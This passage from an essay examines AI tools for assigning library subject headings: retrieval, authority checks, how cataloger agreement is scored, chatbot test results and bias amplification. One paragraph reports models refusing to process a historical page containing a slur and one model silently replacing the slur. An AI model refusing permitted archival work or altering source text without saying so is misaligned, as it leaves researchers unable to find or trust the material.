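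Other projects use the same arithmetic slightly differently. The Digital Orientalist's *Exploring the Future of Library Cataloging with AI and Multilingual Embeddings* (2025) describes a searchable store of embeddings for the topical headings in FAST, a simplified vocabulary derived from LCSH. Liu and colleagues let the model write freely, then replaced any term missing from their list of about 318,500 LCSH terms with the most similar one on it. This similarity calculation could easily replace "National identity" with *Nationalism*, an approved heading with a different tone.

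### Borrowing headings from similar records

A program can compare a new book with books that already have headings, rather than with the headings themselves. Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026) reports that the Library tried this on its whole catalog, using Amazon's Titan Text V2 model to turn about 20.3 million records into embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. When a cataloger starts with a record that has no subject headings, the program computes the record's embedding, finds the most similar existing records and shows their headings, which the cataloger can reuse or modify. Staff have tested the tool inside the Library's cataloging editor.

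The Library described the advantage over generative AI as "no risk in generating false or hallucinated subject headings". That is true in that every suggestion comes from a record in the catalog, but a heading taken from a record can still be out of date, wrong for the new book, or wrong even for the book it was taken from.

Catalogers' past choices affect both which records are retrieved and which headings are suggested. The embedded text included each record's existing headings and class number along with summaries, tables of contents and notes, so two records can be close together partly because catalogers gave them the same label. The suggestions then come from the existing headings on the retrieved records.

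The map of the catalog that the team drew from the embeddings colors records by their Library of Congress class. Downes (2026), in *AI Sandbox Series*, notes that a "Communities" setting instead shows them by the embedding model's own organization. These communities aren't an independent check on the official classes, because the text that the model embedded included the class numbers. The Library itself cautioned that flattening 1,024 dimensions into two gives a subjective view.

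In a second experiment, a language model turned a researcher's question into an invented record with a title, headings, class number and summary. The program embedded this "phantom record" and looked for real records near it. The search returned only real books, but the model's guess at the headings affected which ones. If the model writes an old heading into the phantom record, the search will probably favor books that still have that heading.

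Borrowing headings also carries over what earlier catalogers left out. For example, most of the drag storytime books with a lead character of color had no explicit heading for the character's race or ethnicity. If a new picture book's nearest neighbors are like those, most of them will also lack such a heading. The suggestions will still look plausible, and the cataloger will have to notice the gap unaided.

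### Checking a proposal against the file or the rules

Tang and Jiang add a check to free generation. A model reads the description of a book, or a photograph of its title page, and proposes headings. A program looks each one up in the Library of Congress's Linked Data Service, an online version of the authority files that programs can query. The service returns the approved form and related terms. The model then revises its list, correcting badly formed headings and replacing other terms with approved equivalents. For example, if it had proposed "Online voting", the lookup should lead it to *Internet voting*.

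They built this check into a custom version of ChatGPT, a browser extension that uses Google's Gemini, and a connector for other models such as Claude. *Review of LCSH Recommendation Tool*, a cataloger's account of the browser extension, explains that headings found in the file appear in green and made-up ones in red. The reviewer found the tool useful for theses in unfamiliar sciences, but many of the green headings were too broad or irrelevant, which a lookup cannot detect because it only confirms that a heading exists.

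An authority file also contains a hierarchy, and some tools show it to the cataloger. The Library of Congress (2024) described an earlier prototype that suggested LCSH terms for e-books. Tang and Jiang report that it listed broader, narrower and related terms beside each suggestion, and let catalogers mark a suggestion "Too Broad" or "Wrong". Showing these terms helps a cataloger find a more exact one, but also repeats the Library's decisions about where terms belong in the hierarchy. Such a display would show *Impersonation* as the broader term for *Blackface*, and nothing about racism.

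A program can also check a heading against the rules for building one. Matthew Miller, who wrote the Library's post about the embedding experiment, put such a validator online in November 2026. Miller (2026) explains in *Validating Library of Congress Subject Headings* that the Library's manual runs to 1,600 pages, mostly lists of when a heading or subdivision is allowed. The validator uses 3,628 rules distilled from the manual and 519 summaries of the editorial meetings that settle disputed cases. For example, the manual's list for *Law and legislation* does not include crimes, so *Computer crimes—Law and legislation* looks invalid, but it was allowed at an editorial meeting in February 2014. The validator has to apply that precedent.

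Ordinary code handles the mechanical rules, such as whether a heading may take a place name. Other rules depend on categories that nobody has listed in full. One restricts *History* under certain kinds of art heading, so applying it to *Art, Early Renaissance* means judging whether that heading is one of those kinds. The program sends only that comparison to a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The program then rates the heading valid, invalid or questionable, with a confidence score. It rated *Social change—United States—Finance* questionable, with a confidence of 0.7. A check that needs the model costs about a fifth of a cent.

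Miller tested the validator on 1,000 complex headings that the Library had already authorized, with their authority records hidden. It flagged five as invalid, and by Miller's reading four of those did break the rules. One was *Military supplies—Japan*, since *Military supplies* isn't supposed to take a place name. The test is good evidence that the validator rarely raises false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many invalid headings the validator misses. It also shows that the official file and the official rules sometimes conflict, so a system that follows the file can inherit a different answer than one that follows the rules.

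A model's general training can still affect its individual judgments. One rule for art headings covers those qualified by "national, ethnic or religious groups". Most cases are easy, but people dispute whether some groups are nations, ethnicities or religions, and a model asked to sort them will draw on whichever view its training text favored. Asking narrow questions at least makes this influence visible, because a cataloger can look up the one answer that decided the result.

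### Why approved headings are also old choices

Record reuse and authority checks both remove invented headings by letting through only terms that somebody has already used or approved. This also ties the output more closely to earlier decisions. An unaided model given the book on water shortage could write "Water scarcity". If the vocabulary has no such heading, the lookup rejects the phrase and the model tries again, probably ending with *Water-supply*. The new heading is valid, but it describes the book less well than the rejected phrase did.

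Catalogers have good reasons to accept that loss. An invented heading gathers no other books, and readers can't guess it. An approved heading also has a record, a history and a procedure for changing it, whereas nobody can petition to change a model's phrase, which may be worded differently tomorrow. But the rejected phrases are worth keeping. Chow, Kao and Li, whose ChatGPT experiment Tang and Jiang discuss, suggest putting useful unapproved terms in a separate field for uncontrolled keywords. Readers could then search for "water scarcity" without anyone treating it as an official heading. A library that counted these phrases would also learn which concepts its vocabulary lacks.

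Checking a model's suggested headings against the current authority vocabulary should catch any that the Library has replaced. If the system instead reuses headings from existing catalog records, it can repeat a replaced heading until someone updates those records.

### A replaced heading in 10,000 records

Suppose a library has 10,000 records on one subject. The official heading has changed, but 9,000 records still have the old heading and 1,000 have the new one. A cataloger describes a new book on the subject, and the program retrieves the ten most similar records.

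If those ten are a fair sample, about nine will have the old heading. A program that suggests the most common heading will offer the old one about 99.8% of the time, even though only 90% of the records have it. A program that shows every heading it finds does somewhat better, but about 35% of the time (0.9^10) none of the ten has the new heading, so the cataloger never sees it.

Similar records are not a random sample. A new book's summary probably uses current language, which may put it closer to recent records. Suppose each record with the new heading is four times as likely to be retrieved as one with the old. The odds are then 4,000 to 9,000, and about three of the ten retrieved records will have the new heading, so the old one will still usually be more common. The two would be equally common only if records with the new heading were nine times as likely to be retrieved. Each time a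 cataloger accepts the old heading, the catalog gains another record that a model can retrieve as an example or a later model can train on.

A cross-reference repairs this if the change was a simple renaming. The new heading's authority record lists the old form as a rejected synonym, so the program can look up each heading it has retrieved and replace the old form with the new one. All ten records then support the new heading, without anyone having to update the 9,000 old ones first. Embeddings computed before the change still reflect the old name, but the cataloger gets the right suggestion.

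Now suppose the Library split the old heading in two. Of the 9,000 old records, 5,400 belong under the first new heading and 3,600 under the second. The pointer leads to both, and the old heading alone can't show which one a book needs, because catalogers assigned it before the distinction existed. A program that always picks the more common heading will mislabel 3,600 books. To do better, a person or a model has to judge each book again from its description.

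| Design | After a renaming | After a split |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes unaided | Either form, depending on its training data | The old form or either new one |
| Search of the current vocabulary | New form, if the search finds it | One or both new forms, by similarity to the summary |
| Reuse from similar records | Usually the old form | Usually the old form |
| Reuse, then a lookup in the authority file | New form | Two candidates that someone must choose between |

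In the 2021 changes listed by the Federal Depository Library Program, *Aliens* became *Noncitizens*, while *Illegal aliens* became two headings. A pointer from the old heading to the new one is enough for the first change. A program can also make the second change without reading the book if it has an explicit instruction to add both headings, but a program that replaces each old term with one new term will add only one of the two. The repair step that Liu and colleagues use has this limit, since it replaces each missing term with its single nearest neighbor. If it picked *Noncitizens*, the record would no longer show that the book was about people without legal status.

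### Telling the sources apart

No published study has measured how often current models return headings that have since been replaced. Researchers have counted invalid headings, but that is a broader category. Liu and colleagues class any term outside the LCSH list as a hallucination, which groups headings that were official for decades with phrases no library ever used. The first kind of error suggests that the model learned from old records, while the second may come from general prose.

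The closest published hint concerns a change of format. According to a machine-written summary on the site PulseAugur, Chow's 2026 system for assigning LCSH differed from professional indexing partly in its adherence to recent policy on form subdivisions. The model may have followed the old rule, or the catalogers may have made their records before the new one. This isn't enough to estimate the rate for contested names. A current model's training data probably includes old catalog records, newer records and news coverage of the change, and nobody has shown which has the most influence.

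A tester can identify the source of a model's wording by changing one source at a time and keeping the rest fixed. To detect inheritance from the vocabulary, the tester could give the same model the same book with two versions of the approved list, identical except for the name of one heading. To detect inheritance from records, the tester would keep the list fixed and change the headings on the ten similar records, so that nine have the old form in one run and nine have the new form in the other. The summary has to stay the same throughout because the publisher's choice of words can also affect the result. A blurb that refers to "undocumented workers" could lead to different search results from one that refers to "illegal workers".

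General web text is harder to isolate, because the tester can't remove it from a finished model. The tester can instead take away the list and the records and ask about a book published after the model's training ended, whose catalog entry wasn't in the training data. LCSH uses the reversed form *Art, Renaissance*, while almost everyone else writes "Renaissance art", so a model that produces the reversed form has learned it from some kind of library data. A stronger test would be to fine-tune two copies of an open model on the same records, but with one heading renamed in the second copy's set. Liu and colleagues needed about three hours for one pass through their Texas records with a light form of fine-tuning, so a university library could run this test.

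These tests need to substitute a rival term as well as remove the original. In 2015 "illegal aliens" was in the approved vocabulary, on thousands of records and in much ordinary prose. Removing any one of these sources might not have changed the model's answer, because the other two still supplied the phrase. A tester could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the missing source had no influence.

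## How model-assigned headings compare with catalogers' work

A model's headings rarely match a library's record exactly, but headings from two different libraries rarely match exactly either. A tester needs to know how often two catalogers would disagree about the same book before counting a difference as the model's mistake.

### How far catalogers agree

Tang compared the headings that Columbia, Harvard and Princeton had given to 465,187 works. All three had exactly the same set for 39.4% of them. Tang then compared only the part of each heading before the first dash, called the concept, so that *Sociology—Research* and plain *Sociology* would match. On this looser test, all three libraries shared at least one concept for 93.3% of the works, and only 0.2% of the works had no concept shared by any two libraries. So catalogers usually agree on the main topic and often disagree on how specifically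 to describe it. Most of the older studies Tang reviews found exact agreement between indexers of 10% to 50%, so 39.4% is not unusual.

The Jaccard index measures how much sets overlap. For three libraries, it is the number of headings on all three records divided by the number of different headings on any of them:

J = |A ∩ B ∩ C| / |A ∪ B ∪ C|

It is 1 when the records are identical and 0 when no heading appears on all three. Suppose the libraries catalog a history of the wartime removal of Japanese Americans, and one of them still has the old heading:

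| Library | Headings |
|---|---|
| A | *Japanese Americans—Evacuation and relocation, 1942–1945*; *World War, 1939–1945—Japanese Americans* |
| B | *Japanese Americans—Forced removal and internment, 1942–1945*; *World War, 1939–1945—Japanese Americans* |
| C | The same two as B, and *Race discrimination—United States* |

The three records have four different headings between them, and only the one about the war is on all three, so J is 1/4, or 0.25. Cutting each heading at the first dash leaves *Japanese Americans*, *World War, 1939–1945* and *Race discrimination*. All three records have the first two, so J rises to 2/3, or 0.67. In Tang's data, the median work scored 0.50 on exact headings and 0.86 on concepts.

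The rise in this example comes entirely from counting "evacuation" and "forced removal" as the same thing. So when the disputed words come after the dash, a high concept score can't show that catalogers agree on the wording. When the disputed words come before the dash, catalogers may agree because they had no choice. In 2015, three libraries with a book about people living in the country illegally would probably all have used the approved term, *Illegal aliens*. Their agreement would show that they understood the book the same way, but not that the term was fair.

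Some of the agreement may also come from copying. Three different agencies made the records for only 67,624 of the works, about 15%. Tang reports that the libraries shared a concept for 76.9% of these, against 81.4% in the comparison group, and concludes that copying explains little of the agreement. The difference is small, but Tang doesn't explain why the 81.4% doesn't match the 93.3% in the main results. Catalogers who work separately probably share a concept somewhat less often than the main results suggest.

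Tang also estimated how a cataloger would score on the kind of test used to evaluate software. Tang compared each of the three libraries in turn against the headings that the other two agreed on. On average, a library matched 86.9% of those headings exactly and 93.0% at the concept level, so even a professional would fall short of a perfect score.

For the software itself, the usual score is F1. Precision is the share of the model's headings that are in the answer key, recall is the share of the key's headings that the model found, and F1 combines them:

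F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Tang had a DeepSeek chat model write headings for about 2,000 books, most of them not in English. Its F1 was 0.161 on exact headings and 0.384 on concepts. These scores aren't directly comparable with the human figure of 86.9%, which is a recall, covers only headings that two other libraries agreed on, and ignores any extra headings. Tang scored the model against a pool of every heading from every library, and about 46% of the headings in that pool came from a single library. The gap between the model's two scores is more informative, because it shows that the model, like the catalogers, did much better on the topic than on the exact heading.

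### What tests of chatbots have found

Researchers began testing chatbots on assigning subject headings soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *An Experiment with the Use of ChatGPT for LCSH Subject Assignment* (2024), Chow, Kao and Li concluded that ChatGPT could save catalogers time on theses, but that people still had to check whether the headings were valid, complete and specific enough.

Dobreski and Hastings (2025), in *AI Chatbots and Subject Cataloging*, gave three free chatbots 50 LCSH exercises from a textbook for beginners. In May 2024, ChatGPT 3.5 got 54% right, Gemini 1.0 26% and Copilot 10%. The marking was generous, because Dobreski and Hastings counted only the best of the several headings the chatbots usually offered. ChatGPT offered an average of six per title, and 63% of all its headings were valid. Its most common mistake was to leave off a subdivision, as when it gave *Butterflies*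 for a book that needed *Butterflies—Nomenclature*. Across the three chatbots, only four of the 150 responses got the topic completely wrong.

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Cataloging*, Holstrom tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Copilot on 40 items in 2025. Each chatbot answered four prompts per item, covering LCSH, the Sears List and the two main classification schemes. Of the 320 responses, 80 were lists of LCSH headings. In Holstrom's tables, 147 of Copilot's 360 LCSH headings (40.8%) and 88 of ChatGPT's 340 (25.9%) were unauthorized, although Holstrom attributes both percentages to Copilot in the accompanying text.

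The best part of the design is that ten of the 40 titles were inventions of Holstrom's. No library has a record for *Designing for Hygge* by Tove Johansen, so a chatbot can't look one up. Holstrom's counts give these shares of unauthorized headings:

| Material (ten items each) | Copilot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known books | 29% | 25% |
| Less popular books | 35% | 25% |
| Invented titles | 49% | 26% |
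| Full-text articles | 51% | 27% |

Holstrom concludes that the chatbots, especially Copilot, rely on copying existing records. The figures support this for Copilot, which did much worse when there was probably no record to find. ChatGPT made mistakes at about the same rate whether or not a record was likely to exist, so it seems to have relied on general patterns in headings. For *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks*, it proposed *Cancer—Patients—United States—Biography*, where the Library of Congress has *Virginia* instead of *United States*.

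Copying may also explain why the two studies got different results for class numbers. No chatbot in the textbook test got more than 26% of them right in either scheme, while Holstrom's chatbots matched the Library of Congress for 90% of the real books. In at least one case, Copilot cited a publisher's PDF that had the book's class number in its opening pages, and the textbook's exercises came with no such page. Holstrom's chatbots were also a year newer, which may explain part of the difference.

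Wrong topics were again uncommon. Excluding the invented titles, Holstrom marked 17 of Copilot's headings and 12 of ChatGPT's as inaccurate. Most errors were unauthorized phrases and misused subdivisions, which a program can catch by looking up each heading in the authority file, so these high error rates are a poor guide to how systems with such a check would perform. They are also of little use for judging whether the right heading was the best way to describe the book.

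Archivists and librarians at the University of Texas at Austin judged models' output for usefulness as well as correctness. *Assessing Large Language Models* (Chavez Moutran, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 14 pages from an architecture magazine published in the American South between 1882 and 1932. Six team members scored the results from 1 to 4 without knowing which model had produced them. A 2 meant that the output would help people find the page but contained errors. The models did worst overall on subject headings. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best model on average, scored 2.88 for headings from text and 2.10 for headings from page images. Its short descriptions of the contents scored 3.19 from text and 3.71 from images.

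One of those pages had an advertisement with a racist slur. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini refused to process the page's image, while Claude Sonnet 3.5, working from text, replaced the slur with a neutral word. Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku repeated it in their summaries and content warnings. Only GPT-4o transcribed it without repeating it elsewhere. Chavez Moutran and colleagues point out that refusals and silent substitutions can make historical material impossible to find. A historian of racist advertising needs to find this page, but readers who come across its summary by accident may prefer not to see the slur there. A score for correct headings does not measure how a model handles that conflict.

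Newer models have improved at cataloging, but apparently less at assigning headings. Han (2026), in *Are AI Models Getting Better at Cataloging?*, gave seven publications to ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini and repeated the test eight months later, after all four had changed versions. The newer versions copied details from title pages more accurately and more often indicated that information was missing, but all of them still had trouble with controlled subject terms. Han reports no scores, so the extent of the trouble is unknown. *Generative AI Meets Cataloging Practice* (2026) found that detailed instructions and sample records improved the format of the output but left problems with subject headings. Both studies used small sets of publications. Most of the numerical results come from models now several generations old and are not a sound basis for predicting a current model's scores.

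### When librarians mark the suggestions

Comparing a model's headings with an existing record is quick, but it counts any good heading the cataloger left out as an error. The competition *SemEval-2025 Task 5* (D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues, 2025) tested how much that matters by also asking librarians to assess the suggestions. Teams built systems to assign subjects to records from TIB, Germany's national library for science and technology. The systems worked from titles and abstracts and chose from about 200,000 terms in the GND, the authority file of German-speaking libraries.

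The German National Library's system, built by Kluge and Kähler, came fourth of 11 in the official ranking, which used average recall over lists of 5 to 50 suggestions. Tang describes it as fourth by F1, but by F1 on the top five suggestions it was third among the five teams that Kluge and Kähler list. Subject specialists at TIB then reviewed the systems' top 20 suggestions for 122 records and marked each suggestion as correct, technically correct but irrelevant, or wrong. The German National Library's system came first in this review.

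The scores below are the share of each system's top five suggestions that counted as correct. The lenient column also counts terms that were technically correct but irrelevant.

| System | Answer key | Librarians, strict | Librarians, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annif | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| DUTIR831 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| RUC Team | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| German National Library | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

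Even on the strict count, the librarians accepted about twice the share of suggestions that matched the key. The comparison is rough because the official test covered nearly 28,000 records and the librarians saw only 122. Also, a system that offers five terms for a record with three can't score above 0.6 against the key, and it is easier to approve a term on a list than to think of it. Still, the librarians worked at the library whose records supplied the key, and they found many correct subjects that those records lacked.

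Kluge and Kähler plausibly explain their change of rank by noting that they had not fine-tuned their models on TIB's records, so a suggestion could describe a text well without following TIB's indexing rules. Annif, a toolkit from the National Library of Finland that learns from past indexing, fell from first to fourth when people judged the suggestions. The ranking method also contributed to the change, because the German National Library's lists averaged 18 terms, which put it at a disadvantage when recall was measured over lists of up to 50 terms.

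Kluge and Kähler also looked closely at 50 records and judged that 44 of the 140 terms in the key were hard to work out from the title and abstract alone. For a chapter on agriculture and economic development, the key included *Agricultural policy* and *Economic theory*, but their system proposed neither. A program trained on past records can learn that TIB's librarians tend to add such terms, which raises its score. But it may have learned a local habit instead of anything about the text.

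A later study from the German National Library, *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?* (Kähler, Konermann and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It compared programs trained on past indexing with three methods that use language models. The language models did better when professional subject librarians graded the suggestions, and also on rarely used terms. Rare terms matter for value judgments because small communities and neglected topics are often indexed under them. A program trained on past records has few examples of a heading such as *Indian gays* to learn from.

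### Swedish LGBTQ+ fiction

Disputes over fair wording seldom arise with TIB's records, which are mainly about science and technology, but they often do with LGBTQ+ fiction. In *Exploring AI Capabilities in Indexing Swedish LGBTQ+ Fiction* (2025), Koraljka Golub and Daniel Ihrmark tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 1.5 Flash on 78 works from Queerlit, a database of LGBTQ+ fiction in Swedish and minority languages. Four librarians coordinate Queerlit's indexing to keep it consistent.

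Queerlit's vocabulary has 913 terms. According to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *QUEERLIT database*, 120 of these have no equivalent in the three existing vocabularies that the project compared. Each model received the full list in its prompt and had to pick terms for the LGBTQ+ themes, characters and relationships in a work. The test had two versions, one using the work's catalog record, which contained the librarians' terms, and one using the text of the work. The best F1 was 54% with the record and 14% with the text.

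The 54% score seems low for a test that includes the answers, probably partly because the models added terms that weren't in the records. Golub and Ihrmark judged many of the models' terms incorrect, irrelevant or too broad, and F1 falls quickly when a model adds terms. If a record has two terms and the model returns both along with four others, its recall is 1, its precision is 1/3, and its F1 is 0.5.

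The 14% is harder to interpret because the models did not always receive the whole text. The software cut texts off at a different point for each model. For ChatGPT, the limit was about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), or perhaps ten pages of Swedish. Of the 78 works, 50 had only minor terms, which Queerlit uses for LGBTQ+ themes that make up less than a fifth of a work. If a love affair began halfway through a novel, the key would include it even though ChatGPT was never given that part of the text. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that it would miss the theme in a complete text.

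Longer excerpts might not be enough, though. *Searching for Swedish LGBTQI fiction* notes that such themes may appear only through metaphor, allusions to other works or the contested language of an earlier period. Queerlit's staff wrote a text justifying the inclusion of each work published before 2000, which suggests that they didn't expect every reader to see the theme. Even with the full text of such a novel, a model might identify only a friendship. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with complete texts and have librarians assess the disagreements. Golub and Ihrmark recommend the librarians' assessment, and Golub now leads a further project on language models and Queerlit, described in Linnaeus University's *Queer Metadata in the Age of AI*.

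A model's score also depends on which catalog's records it is compared with. The librarians who made Queerlit's records looked for LGBTQ+ themes that ordinary catalogs miss. A model that found none of these themes in a novel would score zero against Queerlit's record, but it might perfectly match a general library's record for the same novel.

### *Possessed Landscapes*

In May 2025 Laura Daniels, who directs cataloging at Cornell University Library, assigned headings to Tomas Cole's *Possessed Landscapes*. The book is about conservation and sovereignty in southeast Myanmar, where Indigenous Karen communities manage the Salween Peace Park. In *Leave the Judgment to Me*, Daniels explains each choice and compares her headings with the LCSH terms suggested by a browser extension. The extension used the book's title, author, table of contents and abstract.

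Daniels assigned *Indigenous peoples—Land tenure—Burma*, along with eight headings for the social and political aspects of protected areas, land use, ethnoscience and the conservation of natural resources in Burma. The tool suggested six headings. One named the park, and another covered Myanmar's politics and government. The other four, each with "Myanmar" as a subdivision, were *Political ecology*, *Nature conservation*, *Self-determination, National* and *Indigenous people—Land tenure*.

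The two lists share no exact headings, so their Jaccard index is 0. If a program corrects "people" to "peoples" and ignores everything after the first dash, the lists share one concept out of ten, and the index is 0.1.

Very different disagreements count the same in these numbers. *Nature conservation* is close to *Conservation of natural resources*, and most readers would accept either. "Myanmar" breaks the rules because LCSH uses "Burma", but it is the name in the book's subtitle, and the choice between the two has been political since the military government changed the country's name in 1989. *Self-determination, National* is a more serious problem, because a reader who relied on it would think the book argues the opposite of what it does. Daniels had considered and rejected this heading because it concerns nationalism, while the book describes a form of sovereignty opposed to the idea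 of the nation.

Whether to include the park itself is harder to decide. Daniels left it out, reasoning that someone who wanted information about the park would find little relevant in the book. But according to the publisher's summary, Cole explains how the park came about, and a reader interested in its origins might well want to find the book. Daniels expects other catalogers to quibble with the list.

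The tool and the cataloger agreed most closely on *Land tenure*, but their agreement may not mean the heading is a good one. In Bullard's interviews, the same subdivision drew an objection when applied to a book about contested land claims, because it hid the conflict. *Possessed Landscapes* is partly about a demand for self-determination, which "land tenure" also fails to convey.

Daniels was also unhappy with *Ethnoscience*, a heading that did go on the record. It was the closest approved LCSH term for Indigenous ways of knowing, but Daniels thought it marginalized them by treating non-Indigenous knowledge as the unspoken norm. It also lumped all Indigenous peoples together. Daniels wished that *Autonomy* had received more thought.

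### Past headings as the answer key

Daniels's record shows which headings Daniels chose but not Daniels's doubts about them. If a tester used it as the answer key, a model would gain marks for *Ethnoscience*, which Daniels considers marginalizing, and lose marks for *Autonomy*, which Daniels might now choose.

The problem is worst for disputed headings. Suppose it is 2015, and the key for a book has one uncontroversial heading and *Illegal aliens*. A model that returns both has an F1 of 1. A model that replaces *Illegal aliens* with "Undocumented immigrants" has precision and recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.5. A model that replaces it with *Butterflies* also gets 0.5. A model therefore scores best by repeating the Library's judgment, and rejecting that judgment lowers its score as much as a silly mistake does. Concept matching doesn't help, because the disputed words come before any dash.

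A tester can update the key before scoring once the Library has replaced a heading, but not while the heading is still disputed, which is when a fair test of the model's choice would be most useful.

Catalogers' omissions affect the score in the same way. Of the 15 drag storytime picture books with a lead character of color, only four had an explicit Library of Congress heading for the character's race or ethnicity. If a model correctly added one to all 15, a program that used those records as the answer key would mark 11 of the headings wrong, giving the model a precision of 27%. The program would count only four errors, all omissions, for a model that never mentioned race.

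One of Holstrom's examples shows how this can happen with an ordinary prompt. The Library of Congress's record for Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression: How Search Engines Reinforce Racism* has three headings: *Google*, *Search engines—Sociological aspects* and *Discrimination*. Copilot proposed eight, including "Racism in technology". Holstrom correctly marks that phrase as unauthorized and calls the Library's list more succinct. But it is the only one of these headings that names racism, the book's main subject. An error count includes the phrase as a failure of form but does not measure what it adds.

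Holstrom looked directly for offensive headings and found none from either chatbot, even on race, identity and gender. This suggests that the chatbots avoid slurs and obviously dated terms, although it is one person's reading of a small sample. This kind of check can't detect a mild term for a harsh act or a missing subject, because neither looks offensive.

Because every book in Tang's collection has headings from at least two agencies, testers can score a model against a pooled key, with every heading that any library gave the book, or a unanimous key, with only the headings that all of them gave it. The choice affects scores on disputed subjects, though neither key shows which library had the better reason for its heading. If one library out of three assigns a heading for racism, a model that assigns it too is correct under the pooled key and wrong under the unanimous one. If the libraries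 are split between an old heading and its replacement, the pooled key contains both, and a model gets the best score by listing both.

There is still a strong case for testing models against catalogers' agreement. Dobreski and Hastings note "the lack of any real-life answer key" in subject cataloging, so a tester who rejects existing records has to find another standard. One critic's preferences would be a worse standard, and the model's own confidence can't serve as one. When people at separate institutions examine a book and choose the same heading, the choice is probably not due to carelessness or personal quirks. Most books also involve no dispute. A library that wants to group a book on the naming of butterflies with others on the subject has good reason to prefer a model that does what catalogers do.

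Librarians' ratings are less rigid, because a rater can accept a good term that isn't on the record. But they are slow and expensive, so the competition used them for only 122 records. Raters usually have the same training as the people who made the records, so they may approve the same doubtful terms.

Agreement among independent catalogers is the best evidence available on whether a model has correctly identified what a book is about, but it is much weaker evidence on disputed wording. Catalogers at Columbia, Harvard and Princeton can read a book independently, but they all take their headings from LCSH and apply the same rules. When all three records use *Ethnoscience* or *Illegal aliens*, the catalogers may have judged the book's subject separately while relying on a single Library of Congress decision about what to call it.

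## What happens when one system labels millions of records

A model that learns from catalog records can repeat the choices in them. Critics of automated labeling say that models also amplify those choices, applying them to a larger share of records, or in more places, than the human-made records did. The risk is greatest where one system labels a whole catalog, as already happens in at least one very large catalog.

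MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical articles, had over 32 million citations in 2024 and gained more than 912,000 that year, according to *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*. Its labels come from the Medical Subject Headings, a controlled vocabulary for medicine. *MEDLINE Indexing Update* (Sticco, 2024) reports that the library automated all of this indexing in 2022. Automation cleared a backlog of about 850,000 citations and cut the wait for headings from one to three months to one day. The current program, MTIX, is a neural network built only to assign headings, and the library estimates that people check about a third of the articles.

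Use in ordinary libraries is patchier. Dobreski and Hastings cite a survey of catalogers at 26 universities, where 13 used ChatGPT, four used Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two used Google's Bard. Many felt that the tools didn't make them more productive. *Smart enough to mislead* (Frenzel, 2025) describes a survey from early 2024 in which AI did not yet play a significant part in catalogers' jobs. Both surveys predate the current models, so they probably understate present use. Frenzel also notes that several large libraries run Annif, the Finnish indexing toolkit, some without human supervision. The German National Library uses it in its "subject cataloguing machine". In results published in 2021, subject experts there judged 10% of the machine's headings wrong and another 22% less useful.

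### Always picking the likelier label

Suppose 60% of catalogers would choose label A for a certain kind of book and 40% would choose label B. If 100 catalogers each labeled one such book, they would produce about 60 records with A and 40 with B. A program that had learned these preferences correctly, but always gave the more likely label, would produce 100 records with A and none with B.

A developer who scores this program against human records will see nothing wrong with it. Because it always chooses A, it matches a randomly chosen cataloger 60% of the time. A program that kept the catalogers' proportions, by choosing A at random for 60% of the books, would match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so it would score lower even though it keeps the minority choice.

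The standard measure of this effect comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, used photographs in which people had labeled the activity and who was doing it. For an activity *o* and a group *g*, such as women, their bias score is the group's share of the people doing the activity:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / (c(o, women) + c(o, men))

Here c counts the pictures with that combination. Zhao and colleagues calculated the score once for the training labels (b₁) and once for a trained model's predictions on new pictures (b₂), then subtracted:

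amplification = b₂(o, g) − b₁(o, g)

Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training labels and 84% in the predictions, an amplification of 0.18. The average amplification across activities was 0.05. In the cataloging example, amplification is 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40.

Zhao and colleagues also cut the average amplification by more than 40%, with almost no loss of accuracy, by forcing the predictions to stay close to the training proportions. This method would work badly in a catalog because the program would have to give some books label B just to fill a quota, and readers could no longer guess which label to search for.

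*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) refined the measure, showing that it mixes different kinds of amplification and ignores how common each group is to begin with. Comparing a model's output with its training data can also reveal associations that the model has added. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examines an older kind of language model, trained on clinical text, and reports that 65.6% of the significant associations between patient groups and descriptions contradicted the training text.

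Even the most accurate possible classifier can amplify an imbalance between labels, so better engineering can't always remove the problem. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) shows this in a simple case with two classes, where the evidence for each follows a bell curve. Suppose 75% of items belong to the larger class. If the centers of the two curves are only half a standard deviation apart, the classifier puts nearly 99% of items in the larger class, because the evidence is usually too weak to outweigh that class's higher frequency. If the centers are three standard deviations apart, it puts about 76% there, close to the true share.

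By Leino and colleagues' reasoning, a model should amplify most when it assigns disputed headings. A book about water and a book about rhetoric have very different summaries, so a model has plenty of evidence to tell them apart and little reason to fall back on the more common topic. But whether a book on segregated hospitals gets a heading for racism depends partly on who catalogs it, and the summary contains no evidence about that.

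The vocabulary limits how much a model can amplify the majority's choices. LCSH allows one name per subject, so when catalogers disagree about a name, the records usually contain only the winning one, and a model can't make it any more dominant. Amplification matters more for free tags and for choices that the vocabulary leaves to catalogers, such as whether to add a heading at all.

Experiments support this. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) inverted some of the images in standard collections to control how strongly inversion was associated with one class. Models amplified the association when it was partial, but not when the two were unrelated or, in one collection, when inversion fully determined the class. Amplification also appeared mainly when inversion was easier to recognize than the class. A rough parallel in cataloging is a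 book whose title makes its community obvious but not its argument. A model might give Darryl Leroux's book, which disputes claims to a Quebec Métis identity, the usual headings for books about the Métis.

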